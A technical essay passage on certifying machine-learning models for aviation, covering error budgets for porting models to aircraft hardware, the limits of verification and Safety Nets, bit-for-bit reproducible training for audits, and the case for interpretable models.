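Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, take up the problem of showing that the aircraft version still has the properties engineers verified in the trained one. The researchers, from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, distinguish four levels of description:

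| Level | What the description fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The pure mathematics | Multiply each input by its weight and add the results |
| SL1 | The number format, and what happens when a result does not fit | Use 8-bit integers, which stop at 127, and define the result of 127 + 1 |
| SL2 | The order of every elementary operation, and the approximations for functions such as exponentials | Add the products from left to right |
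| SL3 | How the hardware carries out each operation, including where it rounds | Multiply and add in one step, rounding once |

Each level includes everything in the levels before it. At SL3 the trained model and its copy give identical outputs, bit for bit, so whatever engineers verified in the trained model also holds for the copy. At lower levels, rounding may make the outputs differ slightly. Reaching SL3 takes a lot of work, because engineers would have to determine exactly how the training software performs every calculation, and do it again for each new version of the software.

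The most common exchange format, ONNX, doesn't reach even SL1. Valot and colleagues find that its descriptions of the mathematics sometimes omit critical details, and that it doesn't define what happens when a number is too large for its numeric format. A working group has started on a stricter version for safety-related use.

Engineers could accept the differences and repeat every test on the aircraft's hardware. Valot and colleagues propose a cheaper method, an *error budget*. Suppose a model estimates a quantity, and its mean absolute error (the average size of its mistakes, ignoring their direction) must be at most 2.0. The trained model scores 1.7. If moving it to the aircraft shifts an output by some amount, the mistake in that output can grow by at most that amount. The same is true of the average, so:

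error on the aircraft ≤ error after training + largest shift

The trained model scored 1.7 against a limit of 2.0, so the implementation may not shift any output by more than 0.3. A better model allows a less exact implementation. If this one had scored 1.99, the permitted shift would be only 0.01, and the engineers would need a more exact copy.

The method splits verification into two jobs. Data scientists compare the trained model's outputs with the correct answers. Implementation engineers then compare the outputs of the two versions of the model. They don't need correct answers for this, so they could use thousands of unlabelled inputs.

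A classifier needs a slightly different calculation. Run 7 of the runway detector missed 37 test runways, and the limit is 44, so it can miss at most seven more after the move to the aircraft. Engineers can try a range of score shifts and count how many runway pictures each would push below the reporting threshold of 0.5. Suppose seven pictures have scores between 0.50 and 0.52, and the next has 0.53. A shift of 0.02 would then be acceptable, as long as it did not produce too many false reports.

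Valot and colleagues tested the budget on two helicopter networks, one that estimates the aircraft's weight and one that estimates the loads on it. They calculated a permitted shift for each of several error measures and used the smallest. For the weight estimator, the mean absolute error allowed a shift of 0.017, but a measure based on squared errors allowed only 0.008. They ran the networks in most number formats on an ordinary Intel server, and also ran the 32-bit versions on an embedded processor.

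| Number format | Largest shift, weight estimator (limit 0.008) | Largest shift, load model (limit 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, server | 0.0000007 | 0.0000003 |
| 32-bit floating point, embedded processor | 0.0000007 | 0.0000007 |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| bfloat16 (a coarser 16-bit format) | 0.02 | 0.01 |
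| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | 0.1 |

The 32-bit versions pass by a very wide margin. The results for the coarser formats are less certain, because Valot and colleagues mark 14-bit integers and bfloat16 as failures for the load model even though the rounded shifts they report are below the limit.

Valot and colleagues' formula for squared errors also sets too loose a limit in the worst case. If an error of size e grows by a shift d, its square grows by 2ed + d². They bound the 2ed term using the model's average error, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel out. This is reasonable if the shifts are unrelated to the errors. But if every shift made an existing error worse, the weight estimator's limit would be about 0.003 instead of 0.008. The 32-bit versions would still pass by a factor of thousands, while 16-bit floating point would be borderline.

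None of the open-source code generators that Valot and colleagues considered could handle the weight estimator's main type of layer, so they rebuilt the model by hand in an engineering tool. Comparing the two versions would catch a serious mistake in the rebuilding, but only if it affected the output for at least one of the inputs they used. They suggest that future work might prove a limit on the shift, or at least bound the probability that the shift exceeds a limit.

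### When the input is a picture

An accurate copy of a model has the same faults as the original, and nobody can fully verify the original in a camera system. Proof tools such as Marabou must account for whether each unit in a network passes on its total or replaces it with zero. A network with 16 such units, like the sign classifier, has at most 65,536 (2¹⁶) combinations of these two states. The runway detector has about 240,000 units because it applies its patterns all over the picture. The tools rule out many combinations without examining them, but Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the computation required by Reluplex, an early tool of this kind, still grew exponentially with the size of the network.

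Testing every input is no easier. The detector takes a greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels, and if each pixel has 256 possible shades, the number of possible images has 157,827 digits. Most of these images are meaningless noise, but no one can write a formula that picks out the ones with a runway. The lack of a formula is a worse problem than computing time, because without one a program can't check the rule "report a runway whenever there is one" the way it can check "turn away from an aircraft less than 2,750 metres away".

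The remaining option is sampling, which is adequate for verifying a miss rate of 1.5% but impractical for the strictest requirements. On large airliners, a catastrophic failure is supposed to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, a company would need about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

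The usual reply is that the network doesn't have to be perfect if something around it catches its errors. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, offer the most complete version of this reply for a problem with a known right answer. The collision-avoidance system ACAS X chooses its advice from tables that originally took up hundreds of gigabytes, far more than current avionics can hold. A neural network can store most of this information in much less space, but it gets some entries wrong. The researchers therefore run the network on every point of the table's grid and store the correct answer for each point it gets wrong in a small lookup table, which they call a *Safety Net*. In flight, the system checks the Safety Net first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there.

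They tested this on two simplified, open-source systems. In the best configurations, the network was right for at least 97% of the grid and the lookup table covered the rest. Together they were almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. This approach relies entirely on verifying the finished model, since even a badly trained network becomes safe if the lookup table is large enough.

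The guarantee covers only the points on the grid, but aircraft also fly between them. An earlier Safety Net by other researchers covered the spaces between points by proving the network's answers over 304,000 small regions, but only for fixed speeds and one value of the time to closest approach. The full ACAS X systems have up to 10,000 times as many states as the simplified ones. The method also needs a table of correct answers to start with, which the runway team doesn't have.

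For cameras, engineers have to rely on filters and redundancy instead. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study by GE researchers for the FAA, describes a hypothetical level A system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Three cameras feed three networks, each behind a filter meant to block images unlike the training data. If all three outputs disagree for ten cycles in a row, the flight management system announces a failure.

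The researchers believe that, with these safeguards and the other conditions in their argument, it is enough to verify the network after training and again on the aircraft's hardware. Some of those other conditions concern training. For example, they require the training data to include every known variation, other than deliberate attacks, that could affect the output.

Their own results show a weakness in redundancy. The network they considered, trained on simulator pictures from all conditions, had an average squared error of 15.7 at night, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the other conditions. Three copies of it would all perform worst at night, and if they agreed on the same wrong answer, the alarm would stay silent. Networks with different designs and training data should share fewer mistakes, but to show this, a company has to disclose how it trained them.

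### What happens at the next update

The other main objection is that verification applies to one set of weights. If the runway team corrects the 310 mislabelled pictures and retrains, all 24,417 weights may change, and a proof or test result for the old detector doesn't establish anything about the new one. AVSI, an aerospace research body, included this among the certification questions for an industry project, asking when a model needs retraining and how much retraining a change such as a new sensor requires. These questions can't be answered from the model description because it leaves out everything about training.

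Under the FAA's approach, each new version of a learned model goes through safety assurance again before it enters service. The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often companies can update their models. Repeating the verification takes little work for a collision-avoidance network with a Safety Net, because a computer can run the new network over the whole grid and build a new lookup table without manual labelling.

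The runway team has a harder job because its specification allows only one test picture per flight. A fresh test set of 8,000 pictures therefore takes 8,000 flights. Reusing the old set would avoid those flights, but it would bring back the problem of retesting, so the certifier would have to ask what the team changed after seeing run 7's mistakes.

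## Third view: make training exactly repeatable and checkable

Suppose an engineer on the runway team secretly adds 400 of the test pictures to the training set so that the detector will pass. The training record lists the approved dataset with the correct hash, and the team signs the record. A certifier who reviews the process finds nothing wrong, and one who tests the finished detector gets excellent results. But an outsider who repeats the training from the recorded data, code and settings gets different weights, which shows that the record is false.

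This only works if honest repetitions always give identical weights. Otherwise the team can blame a mismatch on rounding. An auditor could allow for small differences, but a tolerance wide enough for honest rounding differences also leaves some room for cheating. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites research showing that dishonest trainers can forge records that pass such checks.

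*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report by EASA and the company Daedalean, describes a development process for aviation that already includes a step for independently verifying that engineers used the data correctly throughout. Repeating the training run would be one way to do this.

Engineers also want exact repetition because it helps them find faults. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, describes large training runs in which a software bug or hardware glitch corrupts the calculation and nobody notices until much later. Developers often look for the cause by comparing loss curves with those of another run, but the curves are too noisy to locate it. If two runs should match bit for bit, developers can start looking at the first operation where they differ. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek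 made the training of its language model deterministic partly for this reason.

### Why identical settings give different weights

*RepDL* (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025) traces the differences between training runs to random numbers and rounding. Fixed seeds control most of the random numbers, but *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (Morin and Willetts, 2020) found that the accuracy of its image classifiers still varied about three quarters as much with fixed seeds as with different ones.

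The rest comes from the order in which computers add numbers. Single precision, the usual 32-bit format, keeps 24 significant binary digits. Near 100 million, the numbers it can store are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million again. Therefore:

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

Training rarely adds numbers of such different sizes, so a change of order usually affects only the last digit or two.

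The order often changes when engineers split the work differently. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) repeated a language model's training run on two GPUs and got the same result bit for bit, but they got different losses when they used four GPUs.

Atomic additions can change the order of a sum even on a single GPU. Each weight in the runway detector's first layer applies to 16,384 places in a picture, and a batch has 100 pictures, so the correction to that weight is a sum of about 1.6 million terms. The GPU divides the sum into blocks and works on many of them at once. With atomic addition, each block adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, and the order in which the blocks finish varies from run to run.

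Software libraries can also switch *kernels*, the small programs that carry out operations on a GPU. Some libraries time several kernels and use the fastest. If two are almost equally fast, the library may choose one in one run and the other in the next, and they may add numbers in different orders.

Moving to a different type of processor introduces more differences. A GPU with more cores may split the sums differently. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) note in *OPEN-1B* that Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. They also note that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different random sequences from the same seed. The data order can change too, because in conventional training programs the number of GPUs affects which examples share a batch.

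### How small differences grow

Suppose two copies of run 7 are identical except that one weight differs by a tiny amount δ. If both copies take one step of plain gradient descent, the difference becomes approximately

δ(new) = δ · (1 − ηh)

where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the loss, the rate at which its slope changes as the weight increases. Where the loss curves upwards like a bowl, h is positive and the copies move closer together, as long as the learning rate is small. Where the loss curves downwards like a hilltop, h is negative and they move apart.

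With η = 0.01 and h = −1, the gap grows by 1% per step. It becomes 16 times larger in one pass of 280 steps, and more than 400 million times larger in 2,000 steps. A real run doesn't stay on one hilltop that long, but it has thousands of weights, and a gap in one affects the others.

Some differences grow suddenly. If a unit's total is 0.0000001 in one copy and −0.0000001 in the other, only the second copy replaces it with zero, so only the first copy corrects the weights feeding that unit. Later, the copies may stop training after different numbers of passes because their validation losses differ slightly.

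Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU. They used the same software, seeds and deterministic settings, but the weights moved further apart as training went on.

### Making a run repeatable

A team that wants identical weights has to remove each of these causes:

1. *Fix the random numbers.* The team sets every seed and saves the state of every generator with each checkpoint. To make the numbers the same on all processors, Donaghy and colleagues calculate the random number at position i directly from the seed and i.
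2. *Fix the data order.* Donaghy and colleagues define one sequence of training examples for the whole run and only then divide it among the GPUs. A different number of GPUs changes which GPU loads an example, but not the step that uses it.
3. *Use deterministic kernels.* The team turns off automatic kernel selection and replaces atomic additions. *TurboPairFormer* (2026) describes two replacements. The blocks can take turns in a fixed order, or each block can store its result for a separate kernel to add up in order.
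4. *Fix the order of all other sums.* Xie and colleagues calculate many sums at the same time but add the terms within each sum from first to last. This leaves plenty of parallel work, because one layer of a common image network has 802,816 separate sums per picture and the GPU they consider has 6,912 cores. For work spread over several GPUs, *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) adds the numbers in pairs, then adds the pairs, and keeps the same pairing however many GPUs share the work.
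5. *Pin the hardware and software, or make different processors round alike.* For multiplying and then adding, Xie and colleagues chose to round once, while Donaghy and colleagues chose twice. Both choices work, but the developer and the auditor have to make the same one.

In practice, steps 3 and 4 are often a matter of choosing the right settings. vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a guide for one training tool, tells users to uninstall a package, choose deterministic modes for two programs and set three environment variables. If the runway team forgets one, nothing visibly goes wrong. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) proposes running an operation 100 times with the same input, hardware, software and seed, and rejecting any claim of determinism if a single bit of the output changes. The team could test each operation this way in minutes before starting a long run.

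Chen, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Training Reproducible Deep Learning Models*, interviewed 20 practitioners at Huawei, who worried that fixed seeds would lead to worse models. The practitioners also wanted to keep the randomness during software testing because it exposes more faults, but then they couldn't reproduce the faults they found.

Chen and colleagues use *record and replay* to make the random numbers repeatable. During the first run, a small program intercepts and saves the random bytes that the operating system supplies. The second run receives the saved bytes instead of new ones. The files took up only 13 to 38 kilobytes, because the training software generates most of its random numbers from a few initial bytes. To make rounding repeatable, they replaced the nondeterministic GPU operations with deterministic ones.

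They reproduced six open-source image classifiers and a commercial Huawei model that forecasts energy use, though the Huawei model needed an experimental patch. They compared losses and predictions rather than weights, so their check was slightly weaker than bit-for-bit reproduction. They also found that with some versions of the Keras library, whether training on an ordinary processor was repeatable depended on how the script loaded Keras and TensorFlow, the framework beneath it. Few people would think of this cause, and a lock file would not reveal it.

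### What exact repetition costs

Fixing the order of additions prevents a GPU from using some of its fastest methods. Srivastava and colleagues say earlier attempts lost significant efficiency, citing Zhuang and colleagues among others. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the increase in training time ranged from 24% to slightly more than double. Training their largest model took 15 hours instead of 7.1. The deterministic operations caused the delay, and recording the random bytes added no measurable time.

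The overhead of exact repeatability now depends mainly on how much the auditor's hardware may differ from the developer's. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduced RepOps, a library that gives identical results on different GPUs, and Donaghy and colleagues later extended it to ordinary processors and Apple hardware. Rhyner and colleagues instead train with 4-bit numbers, which are so short that a GPU can often add their products without rounding, in which case the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Their program checks where this holds and recalculates the other results exactly.

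| System | What can change without changing the weights | Reported cost in training |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core, as Rhyner and colleagues report it | Nothing | 2% more time |
| Chen and colleagues | Nothing | 24% to 114% more time |
| Srivastava and colleagues | The type of NVIDIA GPU | 1.2 to 1.4 times as long |
| Arun and colleagues | The type of GPU, with one GPU per run | 67% to 374% more time for a language model with a billion weights |
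| Rhyner and colleagues | The number of GPUs, and AMD or NVIDIA | 11.8% to 60.5% more time with larger inputs |
| Donaghy and colleagues | NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs or ordinary processors | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long |

These figures come from different models and number formats, so they are only roughly comparable. Rhyner and colleagues checked for identical weights over only 200 steps. Donaghy and colleagues' figure understates the slowdown because it compares their 8-bit training with ordinary 16-bit training. When both used 16 bits, the repeatable version was about 12 times slower on one machine with eight GPUs.

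Companies that run language models have also helped to reduce the slowdown from making calculations exactly repeatable. In such a service, the order of additions can depend on how many requests the computer handles together, so the same question may get different answers. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published *batch-invariant kernels* that prevent this. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that they reduce the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20%. Rhyner and colleagues report that the whole calculation takes 1.6 to 2.1 times as long as usual. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), another team later cut the overhead to about 34% and extended the method to one kind of training. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the overhead of its own deterministic kernels as minimal.

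Longer training time is a weak objection for the models that aviation companies are trying to certify. Run 7 of the runway detector took 2 hours and 35 minutes. Even at 6.8 times as long, it would finish in less than 18 hours. Small models may have a larger relative overhead, since Arun and colleagues measured 312% for a model with 66 million weights and only 67% for the billion-weight model on the same GPU. But the team could accept a far larger overhead on a run this short, and only the ten final runs have to be repeatable.

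### How an outsider checks a run

The team first has to commit to one account of the training. It saves checkpoints during the run and hashes each one. It then builds a *Merkle tree* by hashing the hashes in pairs and repeating this with the results until a single hash, the root, remains. The team gives the root to the certifier. If the team later changes any checkpoint, the recomputed root will no longer match the certifier's copy.

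If the model is as small as the runway detector, the auditor can then repeat the whole run and compare roots. For a large model, the auditor can replay a random sample of segments, starting each from the checkpoint before it. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes such an audit for a language model with seven billion weights. The developer seals the record before a random draw selects the steps to replay. If the developer knew the selection in advance, it could train those steps honestly and cheat on the rest.

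Replaying a random sample of passes can miss cheating that is confined to a few of them. If the engineer used the 400 secret test pictures in every one of Run 7's 41 passes, replaying any one pass would reveal the cheating. If the engineer used them in only one pass, an auditor who replayed five passes at random would have a 12% chance (5/41) of choosing it. Donaghy and colleagues warn that a few examples can be enough to plant a hidden fault in a model, so they want many volunteers to check individual steps until together they have covered the whole run. The auditor also has to regenerate the starting weights from the seed, because otherwise the team could start from weights it had already trained on the test pictures.

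A mismatch doesn't show who is at fault, because the auditor may have made a mistake or have a broken GPU. Srivastava and colleagues use binary search to find the first step where the two runs differ. If the checkpoints match halfway through, the disagreement started in the second half; otherwise, it started in the first. The two sides repeat this comparison on the remaining half until they reach a single step. Run 7 had 11,480 steps, so this would take at most 14 comparisons. A judge with a small computer could then repeat that one step.

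To let the auditor use a different type of GPU, Srivastava and colleagues calculate in a more precise format and round after each layer. Two GPUs usually round to the same number, but occasionally a result is so close to a rounding boundary that one rounds up and the other down. The trainer therefore records its rounding choices, and the auditor copies them where the two would differ. This adds 20% to 40% to the trainer's time and 30% to 70% to the auditor's.

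It also takes a lot of storage. For an image network with 23 million weights, the auditor needed only about 25 corrections per step, but the trainer couldn't predict which ones and had to store over 90 megabytes of choices. At that rate, the full run of 100 passes would fill more than 7 terabytes.

Arun and colleagues narrow the dispute further, to a single operation within the step, such as one matrix multiplication. Their referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources that it takes to run the model. The two trainers save some checkpoints at first, find the interval where they disagree, and retrain only that interval with more frequent checkpoints. With 20 checkpoints at each level, each trainer repeats less than 6% of the training:

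1/20 + 1/20² + 1/20³ + … = 1/19 ≈ 5.3%

With 100 checkpoints the share falls to about 1%, but storing them for a model with eight billion weights takes a few terabytes. The runway team can avoid this trade-off because a full checkpoint of its detector takes about 200 kilobytes. The team could keep one for every step of run 7 in less than 3 gigabytes.

### Whom the auditor still has to trust

Both dispute methods need at least one honest participant. If two trainers collude and submit the same false result, Arun and colleagues' referee has no dispute to resolve and accepts the result. In certification, the regulator or a laboratory it appoints could be the honest participant, but the manufacturer would have to show them the training data. A car maker can't arrange such an audit if its supplier won't reveal how it trained the model.

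Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for an honest auditor, since the trainer would supply a short mathematical proof that it followed the procedure. Producing these proofs is still far too slow, however. Arun and colleagues estimate that it takes at least 10,000 times as much work as running the program. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that needed 22 minutes for one training step of a network with 10 million weights, while their own method took about 6 seconds.

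An audit also has to repeat the calculations that matter. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a check for systems that learn by trial and error, which replays the recorded actions and confirms that they lead to the recorded results. This shows that nobody altered the record afterwards, but not that the claimed training procedure produced it. Likewise, an auditor of the runway detector has to recalculate the weight updates, not just check the hashes of the pictures.

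Even a perfect replay covers only the run that the team submits. The team might have tried 500 seeds and kept the one with the best result. The runway specification guards against this by fixing the ten seeds in advance. Rounding logs give a dishonest trainer a little more freedom, since each borderline choice leads to a slightly different model and the trainer can pick the one it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues argue that a trainer couldn't plant a chosen fault this way, but want more research on what a trainer could achieve.

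The auditor also has to trust the software. Donaghy and colleagues released their training code, data and audit program, but they describe the RepOps library as proprietary. If RepOps has a bug, the developer and the auditor will both reproduce it, and their hashes will still match.

### Old hardware and repeated mistakes

The runway specification names one model of graphics processor. An aircraft may fly for thirty years, and that processor will go out of production long before then. An investigator in 2050 might have the complete record of run 7 but no processor of that model on which to repeat it.

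Part of the reply is that the auditor should repeat the run before certification, while the processor is still on sale. The matching hashes remain valid evidence afterwards. They are not enough for an investigator who wants to correct the labels and retrain, but emulation may help. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) designed tests that reveal how an NVIDIA GPU rounds and the order in which it adds. They used the results to reproduce the matrix multiplications of three GPU generations exactly on an ordinary processor.

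Matrix multiplication is only part of training, and someone has to run the tests while a working GPU still exists. Ordinary processors are also slow. Chen and colleagues' largest model took more than seven days on one, even without emulation. The runway team can make the investigator's work easier by using standard 32-bit arithmetic, as its specification requires. Xie and colleagues support only that format, because the shorter ones follow no common standard and differ between chips.

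The more basic objection is that a repeatable run repeats its mistakes, including the 310 mislabelled evening pictures. Supporters of exact repetition can accept this, because they want the audit to catch false records, and the record accurately shows the labels that were used. A certifier still needs other evidence that the data was right and that the detector is safe.

Exact repetition also helps engineers correct the mistake, though less than supporters say. Suppose the runway team corrects the 310 labels, retrains with the same seed, and sees evening misses fall from 30 to 22. Nothing else differed between the two runs, so the new labels caused the change, but the improvement may still be luck. Changing a few labels at random would also have altered the early steps of training, and those differences would have grown until the run produced a different detector, perhaps also with 22 misses.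 To find out whether the correction usually helps, the team has to compare the old and new labels over several seeds. It could do this almost as well with ten ordinary pairs of runs, without bit-for-bit control.

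## Fourth view: require models that people can read

Matching hashes can prove that run 7 produced the runway detector's 24,417 weights, but an engineer can't tell from those weights what makes the detector report a runway. Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should avoid such models for high-stakes decisions and use ones that people can understand from their structure.

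Her main argument is that an explanation added after training has to be wrong somewhere. Such an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the original, and if it did so perfectly, nobody would need the original. If the two models agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong about the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are.

Even close agreement doesn't show that the two models work the same way. Suppose a model uses age and past offences to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data Rudin has studied, so an explanation based on race could match the predictions closely and still be false. Saliency maps show which part of a picture a network uses, but not how it uses it. In one of Rudin's examples, the map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

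This argument is stronger against using explanations as proof than against using them to find faults. Rudin describes a network that responded to the word "portable" on X-ray images, and she accepts that even a separate explanation would have revealed the problem.

She also argues that opaque models are often no more accurate than readable ones. On data from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs. Fewer inputs also mean fewer typing errors. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three.

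### Kinds of readable model

Suppose an airline wants to predict from sensor readings whether an engine will need repair within 50 flights (the figures are invented). A *rule list* might tell mechanics to inspect the engine if vibration is above 8 mm/s, or if the oil is hotter than 110 °C and the last overhaul was more than 2,000 hours ago. To keep the list short, the training program minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

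With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by more than one percentage point. The total to be minimized is 0.10 for two rules with an 8% error and 0.16 for ten rules with a 6% error, so the program selects the two rules.

A *scoring system* is a model simple enough for a mechanic to calculate on paper. It adds up whole-number points, such as 2 for high vibration, 1 for hot oil and −1 for new bearings, and converts the total into a probability.

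A *generalised additive model* gives each input its own curve and adds the results:

score = f₁(vibration) + f₂(oil temperature) + f₃(hours since overhaul)

An engineer can read each input's exact contribution from its curve. Some versions add surfaces for pairs of inputs. The training program can discourage jagged curves by adding a penalty for bends. If a curve has heights θ₁, θ₂, θ₃ and so on at evenly spaced points, the penalty is the sum of (θₖ₊₂ − 2θₖ₊₁ + θₖ)². Heights of 1, 2 and 3 give a penalty of 0, while heights of 1, 3 and 2 give a penalty of 9.

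*Monotonic constraints* fix the direction of an input's effect on a model's prediction. If mechanics always repaired violently vibrating engines at once, the records would show few later failures among them, and a model might learn that extreme vibration is safe. Requiring that predicted risk never fall as vibration rises prevents this, even in an otherwise opaque model.

Rules about single pixels would mean little, so readable image models take other forms. A *concept bottleneck* first predicts named concepts, such as "painted stripes" or "converging edges", then calculates its answer from those alone. A *prototype network* compares parts of a picture with stored patches from training pictures and adds up the weighted similarities. Both show what the evidence is, while the runway detector's 64 regional scores show only where it is.

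A training specification could impose each kind of readability like this:

| Kind | Requirement (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Rule list | At most five rules; λ = 0.01 |
| Scoring system | At most five terms; whole-number points from −10 to 10 |
| Additive model | At most ten curves and three pair surfaces; a stated weight for the bend penalty |
| Monotonic constraint | Predicted risk never falls as vibration rises |
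| Concept bottleneck | Ten named concepts, with labels for each picture; the last step receives only yes-or-no values |
| Prototype network | At most ten prototypes per class, each a patch of a real training picture |

### Accuracy on tabular data

Rudin's claim is best supported by tabular data, where each case is a row of meaningful measurements. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that required entrants to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that an eight-layer neural network was right in 72.2% of cases, boosted decision trees in 72.3% and a readable additive model in 73.8%. A single decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72%.

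*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in health data. The researchers trained ten models to identify which of 442,067 survey respondents had had a heart attack. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random person who had one above a random person who had not. Once they removed two inputs that tend to follow a heart diagnosis, all ten models scored between 0.8395 and 0.8440. The readable one, an additive model called an *explainable boosting machine*, scored 0.8430. Removing the two inputs lowered every score by about 0.05, eleven times the remaining gap between the best and worst models.

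Broader comparisons are less favourable to readable models. *TabArena* (2025) ranks models across many datasets with Elo ratings, as in chess. The explainable boosting machine scored 1292 and the neural network RealMLP scored 1569, so RealMLP should do better on about 83% of datasets. The strongest competitors are now tabular foundation models, large networks that engineers can apply to a new table without training them for it. In the November 2026 ranking in *TabAbax* (2026), one of these, TabPFN-3.5, was 449 points ahead of a tuned LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees.

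Some recent additive models come closer to the accuracy of the leading models, but they are harder to read. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested one on 300 datasets, where it ranked 11th of 29 models at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at classification. When they withheld whole regions of the data from training, their model lost less accuracy in those regions than LightGBM did on 18 of 22 datasets. That matters for safety because real conditions often differ from the training data. But the model has a surface for every pair of inputs, so with 20 inputs an engineer would have 190 surfaces to inspect. The researchers also trained it without the bend penalty.

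In *BAM*, Koike (2026) objects that the surfaces in such models are often too irregular to check against expert knowledge. His alternative allows only one simple hill-like shape per pair. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pair surfaces.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) changes only the last layer of a foundation model, so that each prediction is a weighted average of training labels. Accuracy on 55 datasets did not fall. An engineer can see which past engines influenced a prediction, but an opaque network still computes how similar the engines are.

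It is also hard to know in advance which readable model to specify. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at classification. A specification for a classifier should therefore require engineers to try several methods.

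These rankings don't determine what a certifier should accept. If the safety requirement allows a miss rate of up to 1.5% and a readable model misses 1.2%, an opaque model that misses 1.0% may not be worth the loss of readability.

### The argument from many good models

Rudin explains the small differences on tabular data with the statistician Leo Breiman's idea that, for many datasets, very different models are about equally accurate. Breiman called this the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same killing. The *Rashomon set* is the set of all models whose accuracy is within, say, one percentage point of the best. If this set is large, it probably includes a readable model.

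The argument starts with noise in the data. Two engines can have identical readings even though only one fails, so no model can predict every failure. A very complex model fits the noise in its training data and does worse on new engines, so engineers have to use simpler ones. Many of these simpler models perform about equally well.

The second step is a geometric argument, which *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) develops formally. Suppose every complex model has a simple model within distance δ, where distance measures how much their outputs differ. If four non-overlapping balls of radius δ fit inside the Rashomon set, each contains a simple model, so at least four simple models are nearly as accurate as the best model.

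The set is hard to measure for neural networks, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers a rule of thumb. If engineers train several very different kinds of model and all perform about equally well, it is probably worth searching for a readable one. The loan and heart-attack data both pass this test.

The argument fails when the outcome has little noise and depends on the inputs in a complicated way. The tables of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X give one fixed answer for each situation, so there is no reason to expect a short rule list to reproduce them. Pictures are similar. As Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out, a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair, and complex networks dominate such problems. (Very easy problems are an exception. Almost any method can read clearly handwritten digits.)

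Engineers also have to compare the readable and opaque models in each operating condition, because equal average accuracy can hide unequal risks.

A large Rashomon set also makes the choice of rules less stable. For one criminal-justice dataset, a search found 1,365 good small decision trees. Rudin sees this as an advantage because experts can choose the tree that best fits their knowledge. But a small change in the data may cause the training program to produce a different tree, so the specification should state how the team will choose a tree.

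### Images and leaking concepts

Rudin reports that prototype networks are about as accurate as the ordinary image networks they came from. Prototype networks show which patches they matched, but the layers that compute how similar two patches are remain opaque.

Concept bottlenecks also look accurate, but *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on how they achieve it. CUB is a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Two common concept models named the right species in 73% and 77% of test pictures. The best classifier given the concepts that human annotators had marked in each picture reached only 37.5%. Those annotations contain errors, so 37.5% isn't a strict upper limit, but it is far below the models' results.

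Much of the extra accuracy seems to come from *leakage*, meaning that the concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they are meant to measure. A score of 0.83 can carry more information than a yes or no. The usual training labels for CUB also assign the same concepts to every picture of a species, so a network that recognises the species can predict the leg colour of a bird whose legs are hidden.

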